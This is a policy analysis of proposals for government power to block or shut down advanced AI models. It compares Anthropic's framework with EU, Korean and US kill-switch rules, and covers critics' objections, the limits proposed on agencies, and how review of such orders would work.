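In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to make the final decision. He compares advanced models to aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This power would cover only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate these dangers. Amodei also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The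 essay appeared on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay, with several options for restraining the agency that would hold this power. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except that it could impose a temporary block if a catastrophe were imminent. The block would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if there were a listed violation, such as a missing report, or if the developer or an independent evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers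 could get expedited court review.

These limits would make it harder for an official with a grudge to single out one company. They would also give evaluators a lot of influence. If the agency's own scientists found a danger that evaluators had missed, the agency might have no power to act on it.

Critics of the June order mostly objected to officials having discretion without clear rules. EFF called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. The Cato Institute (2026) saw the order as a reason for Congress to pass a law constraining the people who make such decisions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. EFF does accept that the cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited regulation,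 if it is rational and even-handed.

Others suspect that a government power to block dangerous AI would serve the company asking for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing the danger to an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market.

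Anthropic's framework partly answers this by exempting small developers. It covers a company only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Large developers of open-weight models would still have a problem, because a regulator would have to be much surer before letting them release a model they can't recall.

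A promise of equal treatment also depends on judges being willing to check that it is kept. Expedited review wouldn't protect a developer much if the court deferred to the agency's view of the danger, as the D.C. Circuit largely deferred to the Pentagon's.

The European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but only in the EU market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

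### Where the proposals agree and conflict

| Power | Who can use it | When | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to suspend | Operator of a high-risk system | When it has reason to see a risk even in correct use | Nobody in advance; the operator informs a national authority |
| Korean emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No dedicated body; the recipient can refuse for good cause |
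| US kill-switch bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a defined incident | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Proposed emergency power over infrastructure | The agency that oversees the system | Serious, imminent harm | Prompt review for everyone affected |
| Proposed power to block models | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A listed violation or a finding of catastrophic risk | A court, on a fast track |

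The American proposals divide authority in much the same way. A company keeps the stopping mechanism working, a public official decides whether to require a stop, and a judge or other reviewer can overturn that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues start from a similar division. They observe that different parties already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, but that no structure connects them.

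The proposals differ most over timing. The kill-switch bill allows orders only after an incident, which protects companies from orders based on speculation. But if the danger is a model that helps people make biological weapons, the order would come only after people had died. Amodei would act before release and accept the risk of blocking some models that would have done no harm. Perez's emergency power falls between the two, since it requires imminent harm but no victims yet.

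They also disagree about what evidence a regulator should be able to see and use. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the information developers have. Anthropic would give evaluators access to its models, but one of its options would prevent the agency from relying on its own judgement. Lu would not let the government access encrypted customer data. A regulator that respected all these limits could learn a lot about a model but very little about what a particular cloud customer was doing with it.

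It is also unclear how many agencies should share the power. Korea gives it to all of them. Perez warns that a single authority would need a way to contact every company involved and confirm that each stop had worked, and that coordination would be even harder if several agencies shared the job.

Operators have little say in most of these schemes. If the kill-switch bill became law and the Secretary shut down the model behind the bookkeeping agent, the provider would have to warn the practice where practicable, but only the provider could ask for reconsideration. It might not ask, even if forty small businesses lose their bookkeeper, because a company that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release has a reason to accept a doubtful order. Perez's proposal would let the practice seek a review itself.
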